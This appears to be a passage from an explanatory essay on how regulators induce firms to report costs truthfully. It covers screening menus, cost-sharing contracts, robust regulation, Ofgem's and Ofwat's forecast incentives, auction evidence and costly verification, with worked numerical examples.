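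The regulator pays a low-cost firm rent to report its cost truthfully, and reduces that rent by making the high-cost contract less attractive to a low-cost firm. It keeps the 8-unit contract at the efficient size because a high-cost firm doesn't want that contract, so shrinking it would give up water worth producing without reducing the rent.

This saving depends on the regulator keeping to a wasteful contract. Once a firm has chosen 4 units, the regulator knows its cost is 4 per unit. Two more units would be worth 10 and cost 8, so both sides would gain by adding them. But if firms expect the regulator to add them and share the gain, a low-cost firm will choose the small contract too.

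### How far to cut

In the general two-cost version, let φ be the probability that the cost is low, and α the weight that the regulator gives to a dollar of profit compared with a dollar for consumers. Armstrong and Sappington show that the regulator should buy from a high-cost firm as though its unit cost were

c_H + (φ / (1 − φ)) × (1 − α) × (c_H − c_L),

where c_H and c_L are the high and low costs. In the example this is 4 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 6, and the regulator buys until one more unit is worth 6, which happens at 4 units.

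When a low cost is more likely, the regulator expects to pay the rent more often, so it cuts the high-cost firm's quantity further. If φ is three-quarters or higher, the adjusted cost is at least 10, which is more than any unit is worth. The regulator then offers only the contract for 8 units at a total payment of 16, and accepts that a high-cost firm will refuse it and supply nothing.

If the regulator values the firm's profit as much as consumers' money (α = 1), the adjustment disappears. The regulator can then pay the firm the full value of whatever it delivers, as Loeb and Magat proposed in 1979. The firm chooses the efficient output because it keeps the entire surplus. A regulator that cares only about consumers could charge the firm an entry fee. The largest fee a high-cost firm would accept is 18, so the regulator gets 18 whatever the firm's cost, compared with 20 from the best menu.

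Many regulators cannot pay firms and control only the price consumers pay. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, give conditions under which a price cap is then the best policy. Suppose consumers in the example value the water as the regulator does. With a cap of 4, either type of firm sells 6 units at that price and consumers gain 18. A low-cost firm keeps a profit of 12, which the regulator cannot recover.

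### When no menu can separate the types

The menu works because an extra unit costs one type of firm more than the other. The large contract pays 8 more than the small one for 4 more units, or 2 per extra unit, which is just enough for a low-cost firm and too little for a high-cost one. Economists call the requirement that extra units always cost one type more the *single-crossing condition*. On a graph of payment against output, a curve through all the combinations that give a firm the same profit is always steeper for the high-cost type, so a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other at most once.

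Now suppose that both types have a unit cost of 2, and differ only in a fixed cost of 0 or 10, which they bear at any output. Take any two contracts, one for q₁ units at a payment of T₁ and the other for q₂ units at T₂. A firm earns more from the first than from the second by

(T₁ − T₂) − 2(q₁ − q₂).

The fixed cost does not affect the firm's choice between two contracts, because the firm bears it under both. The two types therefore rank all contracts in the same order, and no menu gives them a reason to choose differently. The regulator can pay both types enough to cover the fixed cost of 10, which gives the type without that cost a rent of 10, or it can pay less and lose the type that has it. A menu can reveal the firm's type only if it includes a term that one type minds more than the other, and the same condition applies to a two-track menu for AI developers.

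Even when the types differ in this way, there may be no payments that lead each type to choose the contract the regulator wants it to have. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (Lewis and Sappington, 1988) studies a regulator that knows a firm's costs but not how many customers want its product. If each further unit is cheaper to make than the last, the regulator would like a lower price when demand is high. But lowering the price by $1 costs a firm with 100 customers about $100 and a firm with 60 customers about $60, ignoring any new customers. A $100 payment that persuades the larger firm to admit to high demand would also persuade the smaller one to claim it. The regulator therefore does best to set a single price without using the firm's information.

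If each further unit costs more than the last, the regulator wants a higher price when demand is high. Lewis and Sappington find that in this case the regulator can get the ideal result without paying any rent. A firm that claims high demand gets a higher price but a smaller payment from the regulator. If demand is actually low, the firm sells too few units for the higher price to make up for the smaller payment.

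Armstrong and Sappington describe another case in which the regulator can get honest answers without paying rent. Suppose the low-cost water firm reduced its unit cost to 2 by buying equipment for 14, while a high-cost firm has no equipment expense. The regulator offers 30 for 8 units and 24 for 6. A low-cost firm breaks even on the large contract, since 16 + 14 = 30, and would lose 2 on the small one. A high-cost firm breaks even on the small contract and would lose 2 on the large one. A low-cost firm that exaggerates its unit cost must also hide its equipment cost, and the two lies roughly cancel out. In this example, the regulator gets honest answers and efficient output without rent as long as the equipment costs between 12 and 16. Armstrong and Sappington conclude that a regulator might gain by requiring technologies whose fixed costs are higher when their running costs are lower, so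 that a firm that exaggerates one has to understate the other.

### When the regulator can see the bill

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator never learns what the firm spent. Real regulators can often read the accounts afterwards and could reimburse the cost. The firm would then gain nothing by lying about its efficiency, but it would also have no reason to save money. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) analyses a regulator that sees the final cost but cannot tell how efficient the firm was to begin with or how hard its managers worked. A final cost of $90 million could come from an efficient firm that made little effort or an inefficient one that made a lot.

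Suppose the regulator wants a new treatment plant, and the firm is equally likely to be efficient or inefficient. With no effort to save money, an efficient firm would spend $100 million and an inefficient one $110 million. Saving $e million takes effort that the managers value at $e²/40 million and that does not appear in the accounts. Saving $10 million therefore takes $2.5 million worth of effort, and saving $20 million takes $10 million worth. Beyond $20 million, saving another dollar takes more than a dollar's worth of effort.

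If the regulator reimburses all costs, neither type of firm cuts its spending, and the regulator pays 105 on average. If it offers a fixed price, an inefficient firm needs at least 100, because it would cut its spending to 90 and bear 10 in effort. An efficient firm would accept the same price, cut its spending to 80 with the same effort, and make a profit of 10 after counting that effort.

The regulator can do better by letting the firm choose between a fixed price of 95 and a contract that pays 52.5 plus half of the final cost.

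| Firm and contract | Recorded cost | Payment received | Cost of effort | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, fixed price | 80 | 95 | 10 | 5 |
| Efficient, shared cost | 90 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Inefficient, fixed price | 90 | 95 | 10 | −5 |
| Inefficient, shared cost | 100 | 102.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

An efficient firm is willing to take the fixed price, and would strictly prefer to if the price were slightly higher. An inefficient firm takes the shared-cost contract. The regulator pays 98.75 on average. As in the water example, the regulator has made the inefficient firm's contract wasteful. That firm keeps only half of what it saves, so it saves 10 instead of 20, and the plant costs 102.5 including effort instead of 100. In return, the efficient firm's rent falls from 10 to 5, because under the shared-cost contract it would bear only half of each dollar of cost, and its advantage of 10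 would be worth only 5.

With only two types, the regulator could lower the average to 97.5 by paying for exact cost targets instead of a share of the bill. With a whole range of possible types, however, Laffont and Tirole found that the best contracts do share costs in fixed proportions. The menu runs from a fixed price, which the most efficient firm chooses, towards full reimbursement. They restate the result in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988) for a single project. A firm that would spend β without any effort should keep the following share of each dollar it saves:

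1 − (λ / (1 + λ)) × (F(β) / f(β)) × ψ″.

Here λ is what the economy loses for every dollar the government raises in taxes, and ψ″, which is 1/20 in the example, is how quickly saving another dollar becomes harder. F(β) is the probability that a firm is at least as efficient as this one, and f(β) is the probability density at β. For the most efficient firm F is zero, so it keeps everything it saves, as it would under a fixed price.

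Armstrong and Sappington cite Laffont's estimate that λ is about 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in less developed ones. If β is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 110, the least efficient firm should keep 88% of its savings when λ is 0.3 and 75% when λ is 1. In this example, a rich country would therefore lose little by offering every firm a fixed price, while a country that finds it harder to raise taxes has more reason to share costs. The formula gives the half share in the two-type menu when λ is extremely large, which is equivalent to giving the firm's profit no weight.

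When a regulator can observe a firm's final cost, the waste occurs in a different place. In Baron and Myerson's model, where the regulator can't observe that cost, it buys too little from a high-cost firm. Armstrong and Sappington explain that in Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator can usually set the price equal to the observed cost and buy the right amount at that cost, but it lets the inefficient firm spend too much. Britain's utility regulators later offered companies menus that combined budgets with shares of any savings. The theory behind a single menu assumes that the regulator will not use the firm's choice against it later.

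### What the regulator must know in advance

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator knows how likely each possible cost is, but not the firm's actual cost. Burga Idrogo (2015), in *Robust Regulation of a Monopolist*, objects that a regulator may not know these probabilities, because it is dealing with the firm for the first time or because new technology has changed the range of likely costs.

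The water firm still reports its cost truthfully when the regulator misjudges the probabilities, because its choice between 24 for 8 units and 16 for 4 doesn't depend on the regulator's beliefs. The error only means that the regulator offers a menu that isn't the best one. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of a low cost at 50%. If the true chance is 20%, the menu yields 17.6 on average, while the best menu would yield 18.5. If the true chance is 80%, it yields 22.4 instead of 25.6.

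Being wrong about which costs are possible is a more serious problem for the regulator. A firm with a unit cost of 5 would refuse both contracts. A firm with a unit cost of 3 would choose 4 units and earn 4, and the regulator would mistake it for a high-cost firm.

Economists have responded by designing rules that work acceptably well even in the worst case. Burga Idrogo assumes that the regulator knows the average cost but may underestimate how widely costs vary. In his model, every unit is worth the same to consumers. A regulator that knew the distribution of costs would have the firm produce at full capacity if its cost was below a threshold and produce nothing otherwise. A regulator that guards against the worst distribution instead reduces output gradually as the reported cost rises, so that its expected result does not depend on which distribution is correct.

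Laffont and Tirole's problem can have a simpler solution when the buyer plans for the worst case. In a 2014 paper cited by Burga Idrogo, Garrett considers a buyer that does not know how costly effort is to the firm and wants to limit the most it can expect to pay. Garrett found that this buyer should offer just two options, a fixed price and full reimbursement. In the treatment plant example, a choice between a fixed price of 90 and full reimbursement would cost 100 on average, only 1.25 more than the menu with a shared-cost contract.

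Guo and Shmaya (2025), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, assume that the regulator knows only an upper limit on what any consumer would pay and has no probabilities for costs or demand. They judge a policy by its *regret*, the difference between what the regulator would have got with full information and what it actually gets. They look for the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the regulator cares only about consumers, it can minimize their worst-case loss by capping the price at half of the most any consumer might pay. Suppose that upper limit is $10 and every consumer would pay it. With a cap of $5, a firm with no costs makes $5 per consumer, which a fully informed regulator would have given to consumers. A firm with fixed costs of $5 per consumer can at best break even, so it may not produce. Consumers would then also lose $5 each, the difference between the $10 they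 would pay and the $5 cost. A higher cap would make the first loss larger, and a lower cap would make the second larger.

In the water example, the regulator knows what the water is worth, so Guo and Shmaya's rule becomes a promise to pay half the value of whatever the firm delivers. A firm with a unit cost of 2 would deliver 6 units and a firm with a unit cost of 4 would deliver 2, leaving the regulator with 21 and 9 respectively. The average is 15, compared with 20 under Baron and Myerson's menu, but Guo and Shmaya's rule works for any cost the firm might have, including a unit cost of 3 or a large fixed cost.

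In intermediate cases, the regulator can decide which options to offer before it knows the probabilities. *Screening Frontiers* (Yang, 2026) gives conditions under which the same options are best for every distribution of types, and only their prices depend on the distribution. One application is to a monopolist that knows enough about its customers to charge each of them a different price. Yang finds conditions on costs and customers' values under which the regulator should require the monopolist to charge everyone the same price, and then use Baron and Myerson's method to set the taxes and subsidies.

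When the regulator also values the firm's profit, Guo and Shmaya's rule can include a subsidy for each unit sold, with a limit on the total subsidy. They compare the subsidy to the guaranteed prices that many countries pay for renewable electricity and use Spain to show why the limit matters. Between about 2007 and 2009, Spain's guaranteed price for solar power attracted so much investment that the payments reached as much as $26.4 billion, and the government suspended the scheme after taxpayers protested.

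## What happened when real firms were asked for their costs?

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, offered a menu much like Laffont and Tirole's to the monopoly companies that own the country's gas pipes and power lines. Every few years, Ofgem sets each company a budget, and a company that spends less keeps part of the difference. A company that expects to spend £100 million therefore gains if it can persuade Ofgem that it needs £120 million.

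### How Ofgem paid for accurate forecasts

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework Consultation* (2018) explains the Information Quality Incentive (IQI), which the regulator designed to remove this temptation. Each company forecast its total spending, and Ofgem made its own estimate of what an efficient company would need. Ofgem gave the company's forecast a weight of 25% and its own estimate a weight of 75%, so a higher forecast raised the company's budget slightly. But a company with a higher forecast also kept a smaller share of any savings and received a smaller upfront reward, which became a penalty if the forecast was high enough.

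These are some of the figures Ofgem published for electricity and gas transmission companies in *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018). Amounts are in millions of pounds, for a company that Ofgem thinks should spend £100 million.

| Company's forecast | Budget | Share of savings or overspending | Upfront reward | Result if it spends 100 | Result if it spends 110 | Result if it spends 120 |
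|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 2.50 | **2.50** | −2.50 | −7.50 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 48% | 1.19 | 2.38 | **−2.38** | −7.13 |
| 120 | 105 | 45% | −0.25 | 2.00 | −2.50 | **−7.00** |
| 130 | 107.5 | 43% | −1.81 | 1.38 | −2.88 | −7.13 |

A company that forecasts 120 and spends 110 exceeds its budget by 5. It bears 45% of that, or 2.25, and pays the penalty of 0.25, so it loses 2.50. If it had forecast 110, it would have lost 2.38. In each of the last three columns, the company does best in the row where its forecast matches its spending. This is because a lower forecast gives the company a larger share of both its savings and any excess. A company that expects to spend little therefore prefers a low forecast, while one that expects to overspend prefers a higher one.

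The reward for accuracy is very small, however. The published figures fit a formula in which a company whose forecast is wrong by d% of Ofgem's estimate loses d²/800% of that estimate, compared with an accurate forecast. If the estimate is £100 million, exaggerating by £10 million costs the company £125,000, and exaggerating by £20 million costs £500,000. The matrix for gas distributors rewarded accuracy even less. In Ofgem's example, a company that forecasts £105 million and spends £85 million earns £12.1 million, when an accurate forecast would have earned it £12.4 million.

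The matrix makes an honest forecast the best choice only if the company cannot influence Ofgem's estimate. If the estimate rises by £1 million, the company gains about £500,000. A £10 million exaggeration is therefore profitable if it raises the estimate by more than about £250,000. If every £1 of exaggeration raised Ofgem's estimate by 10p, a company that expected to spend £100 million would do best to forecast about £122 million.

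### What the companies spent

Ofgem used the IQI in RIIO-1, the set of price controls that began in 2013. By September 2018, most of the companies were more than halfway through the period, and Ofgem could compare their original forecasts with what they now expected to spend by the end. The forecasts were between 1% and 23% too high, depending on the sector and on whether Ofgem had "fast-tracked" the company by accepting its plan early.

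Ofgem had cut the forecasts of the companies it did not fast-track, and many still spent less than their reduced budgets. In its *Open letter on the RIIO2 framework* (2017), Ofgem expected gas distributors to spend 12.3% less than their allowances over the whole period. The consultancy CEPA reported in its *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018) that most network companies expected to underspend.

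An underspend does not prove that a company lied. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could reflect real efficiencies. It had also given companies a fixed allowance for wages and material costs to rise faster than general prices, and those costs rose less than expected. Nearly all the companies defended the IQI and said that specific events explained the gap. But Ofgem (2018) noted that companies had forecast their costs too high over successive price controls, which makes luck a weaker explanation. In March 2018, Utility Week quoted the regulator as finding it "very hard to conclude that the IQI was effective" at getting companies to reveal their costs. Ofgem could not know what the companies would have forecast without the IQI.

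Ofgem concluded that the scheme needed two conditions that did not hold. The regulator's estimate had to be independent of the company's plan, but company forecasts influenced it. Companies also had to maximise expected profit, but their managers might dislike risk or earn bonuses for beating targets. A manager who gets a bonus for coming in under budget will want a generous budget even if the company loses £125,000 by asking for it.

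Companies also had trouble knowing what a forecast would earn them. Several asked Ofgem to publish the matrix before their plans were due, as the definition of a mechanism requires. British Gas, which pays electricity distributors to use their networks, appealed against a change Ofgem had made to the distributors' upfront rewards and penalties. *Electricity distribution*, an analysis by the economic consultancy Oxera, reports that the Competition and Markets Authority partly upheld the appeal and reduced the distributors' revenue by about £105 million, or less than 0.4%.

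### What replaced the menu

Ofgem considered making the IQI stronger. Under an illustrative new matrix, companies would have kept between 20% and 80% of their savings. Its inaccurate forecast would have cost the company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million £2 million instead of £0.3 million. But companies would then have faced a large penalty for a modest disagreement with Ofgem's estimate, and a stronger matrix would not make that estimate independent.

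Another option was to stop relying on the forecast where Ofgem could not check it. For example, a company might forecast spending of £1,000 million, of which Ofgem can independently estimate £600 million from past spending or from other companies. If Ofgem lets the company keep 50% of savings on the part it can estimate and nothing on the rest, the company's overall share is 30%. Companies then keep a larger share of savings when Ofgem can estimate more of their costs, and they have less to gain by exaggerating costs that only they can judge.

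Utility Week later reported that Ofgem planned to drop both the IQI and fast-tracking from most of the next price controls. For electricity distribution, Oxera (2020) describes proposals to base each company's share of savings on Ofgem's confidence in its cost estimates, and to reward good business plans separately. Oxera (2025) calculates that Ofgem's final decisions for the third round of controls allowed 85% of the spending that companies requested, compared with 84% in the second round. Ofgem and the companies disagreed about whether the other 15% was efficient, and some of those requests may have been honest.

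### The water companies' menu

The water regulator for England and Wales, Ofwat, used a similar menu in its 2014 price review, but published its own cost estimates before companies chose from it. Anglian Water, one of those companies, points out in *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015) that this removed any value the choice had as information, because Ofwat had already set a company's budget by the time the company revealed what it expected to spend.

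The choice could still have encouraged companies to commit to lower spending. But for a company that would end up spending 10% less than Ofwat's estimate, choosing accurately raised the reward only from 5.00% to 5.10% of the estimate. Anglian Water counted 26 final choices, 20 of which kept the position implied by the company's business plan. Two of the companies that moved said they wanted to avoid recalculating other rewards and penalties. Bristol Water, whose plan implied spending 30% more than Ofwat's estimate, moved to 25% before appealing against its price control.

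Anglian Water also surveyed all 18 companies and received 12 replies. Eleven of the 12 rated the importance of the menu choice at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Ten rated another incentive, Ofwat's public grading of business plans, at 4 or 5. Companies wanted the top grade and particularly wanted to avoid the embarrassment of having to resubmit. One industry employee reportedly said their chief executive would want to win any such competition.

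Anglian Water concluded that the grades had encouraged honesty better than the menu had. Its evidence shows that companies cared about their grades, but not that their forecasts were accurate. It was also a regulated company arguing for simpler regulation, although its figures on how little the menu paid follow directly from Ofwat's matrix.

For the 2019 review, Ofwat designed a scheme that rewarded low forecasts instead of accurate ones. Suppose Ofwat estimates costs of £100 million and a company will spend £90 million. According to the table that Ofgem reproduced, the company keeps £4 million if it forecast £110 million, £6 million if it forecast £90 million, and £6.5 million if it forecast £80 million. A company that spends £110 million loses £6 million if it forecast that amount, but £5 million if it forecast £100 million or less.

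A forecast of £80 million is therefore at least as profitable as any other in the table, whatever the company expects to spend, so the scheme is not incentive compatible. A company's only reason to submit a higher forecast is the fear that a low one will lead the regulator to set a lower budget. Ofgem raised this concern when it considered copying the scheme. A regulator that uses such a scheme may get lower requests, but it cannot infer from them what a company really expects to spend.

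### Banks that bid honestly when they could have gained by lying

The Bank of England's liquidity auctions provide evidence on the other side. Banks and building societies bid for loans of central bank reserves, and every winner pays the same interest margin for a given type of collateral. As in a single-price permit auction, a large bidder may be able to lower the price by asking for less than it wants or bidding below its true value.

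Grace (2024), in *Competing models of the Bank of England's liquidity auctions*, studied 24 auctions held between June 2010 and May 2012, with about eight bidders in each. Nobody outside a bank knows what a loan is worth to it, so Grace estimated this value from the bids, using two models. In the first, banks bid their true values. In the second, they choose their bids to maximise expected profit, so Grace inferred the values that would have made those bids optimal.

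Grace then compared the two sets of inferred values with how competitive each auction was. The number of rivals affects how much a bank gains by shading its bid, but should not affect what a loan is worth to it. So if a model is right, its inferred values should not vary with the amount of shading predicted from the level of competition. The truthful model did better on this test than the profit-maximising one.

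Grace offers two explanations. First, a bank that is risk-averse enough will bid close to its true value, because bidding lower might lose it a loan that it wanted at the going price. Second, the best strategy is complicated to work out, and banks that bid truthfully would still have earned up to 95% of what they would have earned with an approximately optimal strategy. If working out the better strategy cost more than about 5% of a bank's gains, truthful bidding made sense even if the bank did not mind risk.

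The test has limits. It shows only which model is closer to the truth, and both could be wrong. It also assumes that one bank's private information would not change another's view of what a loan is worth. That assumption is more plausible for 2010–12 than for a banking panic, when heavy bidding might be a sign of trouble. For loans against the safest collateral, the price was usually near the minimum of zero, so a bank had little room to push it down.

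Many of the British utilities overstated their spending although they stood to gain slightly by being honest, while the banks seem on the whole to have bid honestly although they stood to gain slightly by shading their bids. In both cases, the gain was small enough for caution, simplicity or a manager's own targets to outweigh it. Firms seem to follow the incentives more closely when more is at stake. Grace cites work by Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller on electricity auctions in Texas, in which large bidders came close to the most profitable strategy and small ones did not.

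### Television stations

The stakes were large in 2016 and 2017, when the United States Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the spectrum to mobile phone companies. Participation was voluntary. The FCC offered each station a price and lowered it in rounds, and a station that found the price too low could leave and keep broadcasting. When the FCC could no longer find a channel for a station in the smaller band left for television, it stopped lowering that station's price and had to buy the station's rights if the auction closed.

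Station owners never had to state what their licences were worth. As in the clock auctions that people handle well in the laboratory, an owner with a single station did best to stay in the auction until the price fell to its licence's true value.

The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz of spectrum, but it would have had to pay stations about $86 billion, several times what the mobile companies were willing to spend. It reduced the target three times and cleared 84 megahertz. It paid about $10 billion to 175 stations, which either stopped using their channels or moved to less valuable ones. The mobile companies paid about $20 billion.

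In the clock auction, an owner of several stations has a reason to withhold some of them, just as an owner of two plants could gain by keeping one out of the river auction. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, document that many stations belonged to such owners. They estimated what each station was worth, simulated the auction with and without withholding, and found that withholding raised the total paid to stations by 13.5% to 42.4%.

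This result comes from a simulation, so it estimates what owners could gain by withholding stations and does not identify stations that anyone withheld. But the incentive follows from the auction rules, and the amounts involved would easily have paid for expert advice. In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, the researchers still describe the auction as a socially valuable reallocation of spectrum and suggest that future designs take joint ownership into account.

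Withholding stations does harm beyond raising payments to their owners. The FCC could complete the auction only if the mobile companies paid enough to cover the cost of buying out the stations. *Supply Reduction in the Broadcast Incentive Auction* points out that higher station prices can therefore mean less spectrum is transferred, and that the wrong stations risk going off the air. Truthful bidding was a good assumption for owners with one station but failed for owners with several, and the FCC's rules treated both alike.

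### Customers who inflate their baselines

Electricity companies often find it cheaper to pay customers to use less on a hot afternoon than to run another power station. They pay for the reduction from a *baseline*, an estimate of what the customer would have used without the payment. A meter can't record that amount, so companies usually estimate it from the customer's use on recent days. A customer that uses more than usual on those days will later get paid for returning to normal.

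The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which polices wholesale electricity markets in the United States, accused a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, of inflating its baseline in 2007 to collect payments for reductions it had not made. The mill normally generated most of its own electricity. According to the commission, it ran its generator at reduced power while the grid operator was measuring its baseline, bought the missing electricity from the grid, and then returned to normal. In a 2013 settlement, the mill's owner agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and give back about $2.8 million.

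Checking the meter readings would not expose such a scheme, because the readings are accurate. The customer changes its behaviour while someone is measuring it. The investigators had to ask why a mill with its own generator had suddenly started buying power.

Deepan Muthirayan and colleagues have proposed letting customers report their own baselines. The electricity company would call on only some customers each time and pay them for using less than they reported. The others would pay a penalty if they used less than they reported. Customers would not know in advance whether they would be called, so they would risk a penalty if they reported too much.

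Suppose a household normally uses 10 units of electricity in an evening but reports a baseline of 14. If the company calls for a reduction, it pays the household 50 cents for each unit below the baseline, so the lie earns an extra $2. If the company does not call, the household uses 4 units less than it reported and pays a penalty of 10 cents per unit, or 40 cents. With a 10% chance of a call, the lie earns 20 cents on average but loses 36 cents in penalties, so the household is worse off. With a 20% chance, the lie earns 40 cents on average and loses only 32 cents, so the household profits from lying.

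The company gains nothing by raising the penalty above the retail price of electricity, because a household can avoid the penalty by leaving the heating on and wasting 4 units. The scheme therefore works best when the company has many customers and needs each of them only occasionally. Landolt and colleagues also apply their preference questions to demand response, but they test the method in a numerical simulation, where no household has a real bill to reduce.

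### Forecasts of what a new rule will cost

Companies often warn that a proposed environmental or safety rule will be ruinously expensive. They have a reason to exaggerate, because a high enough estimate may persuade the government to weaken or drop the rule. Unlike the utilities, they usually face no penalty if the forecast is wrong.

The best-known example is the American programme to reduce acid rain, which made power stations hold a tradable allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Before Congress passed the law in 1990, industry forecasts of the cost of an allowance went as high as about $1,500. In the mid-1990s, allowances traded for less than $200. Competition among railways explains part of the difference, regardless of anyone's honesty, because it had made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power stations in the Midwest.

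In 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared cost forecasts for 28 rules, most of them American, with later estimates of the actual cost. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. The forecasts came mainly from government agencies, which got some of their information from companies. Any exaggeration by companies would therefore show up only indirectly, after officials had had a chance to correct it.

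Harrington and colleagues found that, for rules made by the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed or per workplace made safer were often accurate. When those forecasts were wrong, they were too high about as often as too low. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules achieved less than expected. Some companies did not comply, and others were already polluting less than the agencies thought. In those cases the agencies probably overestimated the benefits too.

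Forecasts of unit cost were consistently too high only for rules that used taxes or tradable permits. These rules let companies choose how to reduce their pollution, so companies can profit from finding cheaper methods, which forecasters cannot easily predict. If exaggeration were the main cause, forecasts should also have been consistently too high for ordinary rules, which companies have at least as much reason to fight. This suggests that innovation explains a good part of the error, although the sample was only 28 rules and researchers could include only those whose actual costs someone had later measured.

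Ofgem had the same difficulty explaining why its companies had underspent. A company that forecasts £120 million and spends £100 million may have lied, or may have found a saving it did not foresee. To tell the difference, a regulator needs evidence of what the company expected when it made the forecast, such as its managers' internal budget. In 2018 Ofgem considered asking auditors for help, and decided that they could confirm past spending but would be far less effective at holding managers to account for their forecasts.

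## How much checking does honest reporting need?

A regulator that can check reports afterwards can also give firms a reason to be honest by punishing those whose reports turn out to be false. Ofgem could not do this with forecasts, because no inspection can show what a manager expected. Regulators can do it with facts that leave evidence, such as past spending, an exam score or the quality of delivered goods. We assume for now that the inspector is honest and that firms provide evidence only when asked.

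Take a firm that would gain $10 million by overstating its clean-up costs. If an inspection exposes the lie with probability p and the fine is F, lying earns 10 − pF on average, so the firm reports honestly if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the lie.

To deter a lie worth $10 million, a regulator that catches every liar needs a fine of just over $10 million. The fine must exceed $100 million if the regulator catches one liar in ten, and $10 billion if it catches one in a thousand. Inspections cost money, while the regulator never has to collect a fine that deters everyone. The cheapest policy therefore seems to be an enormous fine and almost no inspections.

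Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) prove a version of this in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*. If the fine is k times the difference between the best and worst outcomes a party could face, the regulator needs to inspect only n/k of n parties on average, so if the fine grows in proportion to n, the average number of inspections stays the same however many parties there are. They doubt that anyone could enforce such fines. The result also requires that the regulator be able to inspect any party. In their example, a bridge is worth building only if enough residents value it highly. If there are no payments and honesty has to be as obviously best as it is in a clock auction, the planner must be able to inspect almost all the residents when there are many of them.

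### What limits the fine

A firm with $50 million cannot pay a fine of $100 million, and a court may refuse to impose one. Economists call this limit on penalties *limited liability*. If the regulator can collect at most $50 million, it must catch at least one liar in five to deter a lie worth $10 million to the firm.

Honest firms are a further reason for restraint, because some of them will be fined by mistake. An accountant may enter a figure in the wrong column, or the inspector's instrument may be faulty. Let d be the probability that a liar has to pay the fine, and e the probability that an honest firm does. An honest firm earns B inside the scheme before any fines, and a liar earns an extra G. On average, the honest firm ends up with B − eF and the liar with B + G − dF. Honesty is at least as profitable as lying if F is at least G/(d − e). The honest firm is willing to take part if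 F is at most B/e. The fine therefore has to satisfy

G/(d − e) ≤ F ≤ B/e.

Suppose G is $10 million, B is $6 million, and the regulator inspects every firm and catches 80% of liars. The possible fines then depend on how often the inspection wrongly fails an honest firm.

| Honest firms that fail | Smallest fine that deters lying | Largest fine that honest firms accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3 | 60 |
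| 20% | 16.7 | 30 |
| 30% | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 25 | 15 |

At 40%, any fine large enough to deter liars also drives honest firms away. In general, a suitable fine exists only if d/e is at least 1 + G/B, which is 2.67 here.

Inspecting fewer firms does not change this condition. If the regulator inspects one firm in ten, d and e both fall to a tenth, and both limits on the fine become ten times as large. With the most accurate inspection in the table, the fine could then be anything from $143 million to $600 million. If limited liability means firms can pay at most $50 million, the regulator has to inspect at least 29% of them.

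These limits assume that firms care only about average profit. With one inspection in ten, an honest firm makes a profit of $6 million but has a 1% chance of a fine of at least $143 million. A cautious firm might well refuse to take part, even though the fines would cost it only $1.4 million on average. If the scheme is compulsory, the regulator can ignore the upper limit, but some honest firms will then be worse off.

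### Checking only bad news

If inspections cannot be very rare, the regulator has to decide which reports to inspect. Robert Townsend first analysed this choice in 1979 with his model of *costly state verification*, in which one party privately observes its income, the other can pay to see it, and either can make payments to the other. Townsend assumed that the informed party dislikes risk. In 1985, Douglas Gale and Martin Hellwig applied the idea to a borrower that cares only about average profit, which makes the answer easier to derive.

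Suppose a borrower's revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the borrower sees it, but the lender can pay 5 to inspect the books. The lender needs to receive 30 on average after paying for inspections, and decides in advance which revenue reports to inspect.

All reports that the lender does not inspect must require the same repayment, R, because otherwise the borrower would choose the report with the smallest repayment. A borrower with revenue below R cannot pay R, so the lender has to inspect reports of revenue below R. The more the lender takes after these inspections, the lower R can be and the fewer inspections are needed, so the lender takes all the revenue.

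Here R is 40. There is a 60% chance that the borrower pays 40 and the lender does not inspect. Otherwise the lender inspects and collects 20 on average, or 15 after the cost of the inspection. The lender therefore receives an average of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30, net of inspection costs. This is an ordinary loan, in which the borrower either pays a fixed amount or goes through bankruptcy, which is the inspection.

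To save money, the lender could inspect only some of the borrowers that report low revenue and take everything from those it catches lying. A borrower with revenue of 100 keeps 60 by paying, so a 40% chance of inspection is enough to stop it from claiming to have nothing. But a borrower with revenue of 40 keeps nothing by paying, so it gains from lying unless inspection is certain. Lying is therefore expensive to deter when honesty leaves a party with nothing, and several later mechanisms reduce inspections by giving the worst-off parties a little more.

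### One prize and no money

A government may have to choose a town for a new hospital, and every town wants it, even if another town would be a better location. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies choices like this, in which the government cannot use payments but can check a town's claim before deciding.

Suppose a government is choosing which of two towns gets a hospital, and the hospital's value in each town is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each town knows its own value, and the government can learn it exactly by commissioning a study, which costs 0.08. If the government believed the higher report without checking, both towns would report 1. It could instead study whichever town reported the higher value, and give that town the hospital only if the study confirmed the report. Both towns would then be honest. The higher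 of the two values is 0.667 on average, so the government would get an average of 0.667 − 0.08 = 0.587, compared with 0.5 if it chose a town at random without a study.

Under the best rule, the government chooses one town in advance as the favoured one, say town A. If town B reports less than 0.4, town A gets the hospital without a study. If town B reports more than 0.4, the government studies the town with the higher report and gives it the hospital if its report was true. This yields 0.608 on average and requires a study only 60% of the time.

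Town A has no reason to lie under this rule. When town B's report is below 0.4, town A gets the hospital whatever it reports. When town B's report is above 0.4, town A can win only by reporting the higher value and having a study confirm it. Town B can win only after a study.

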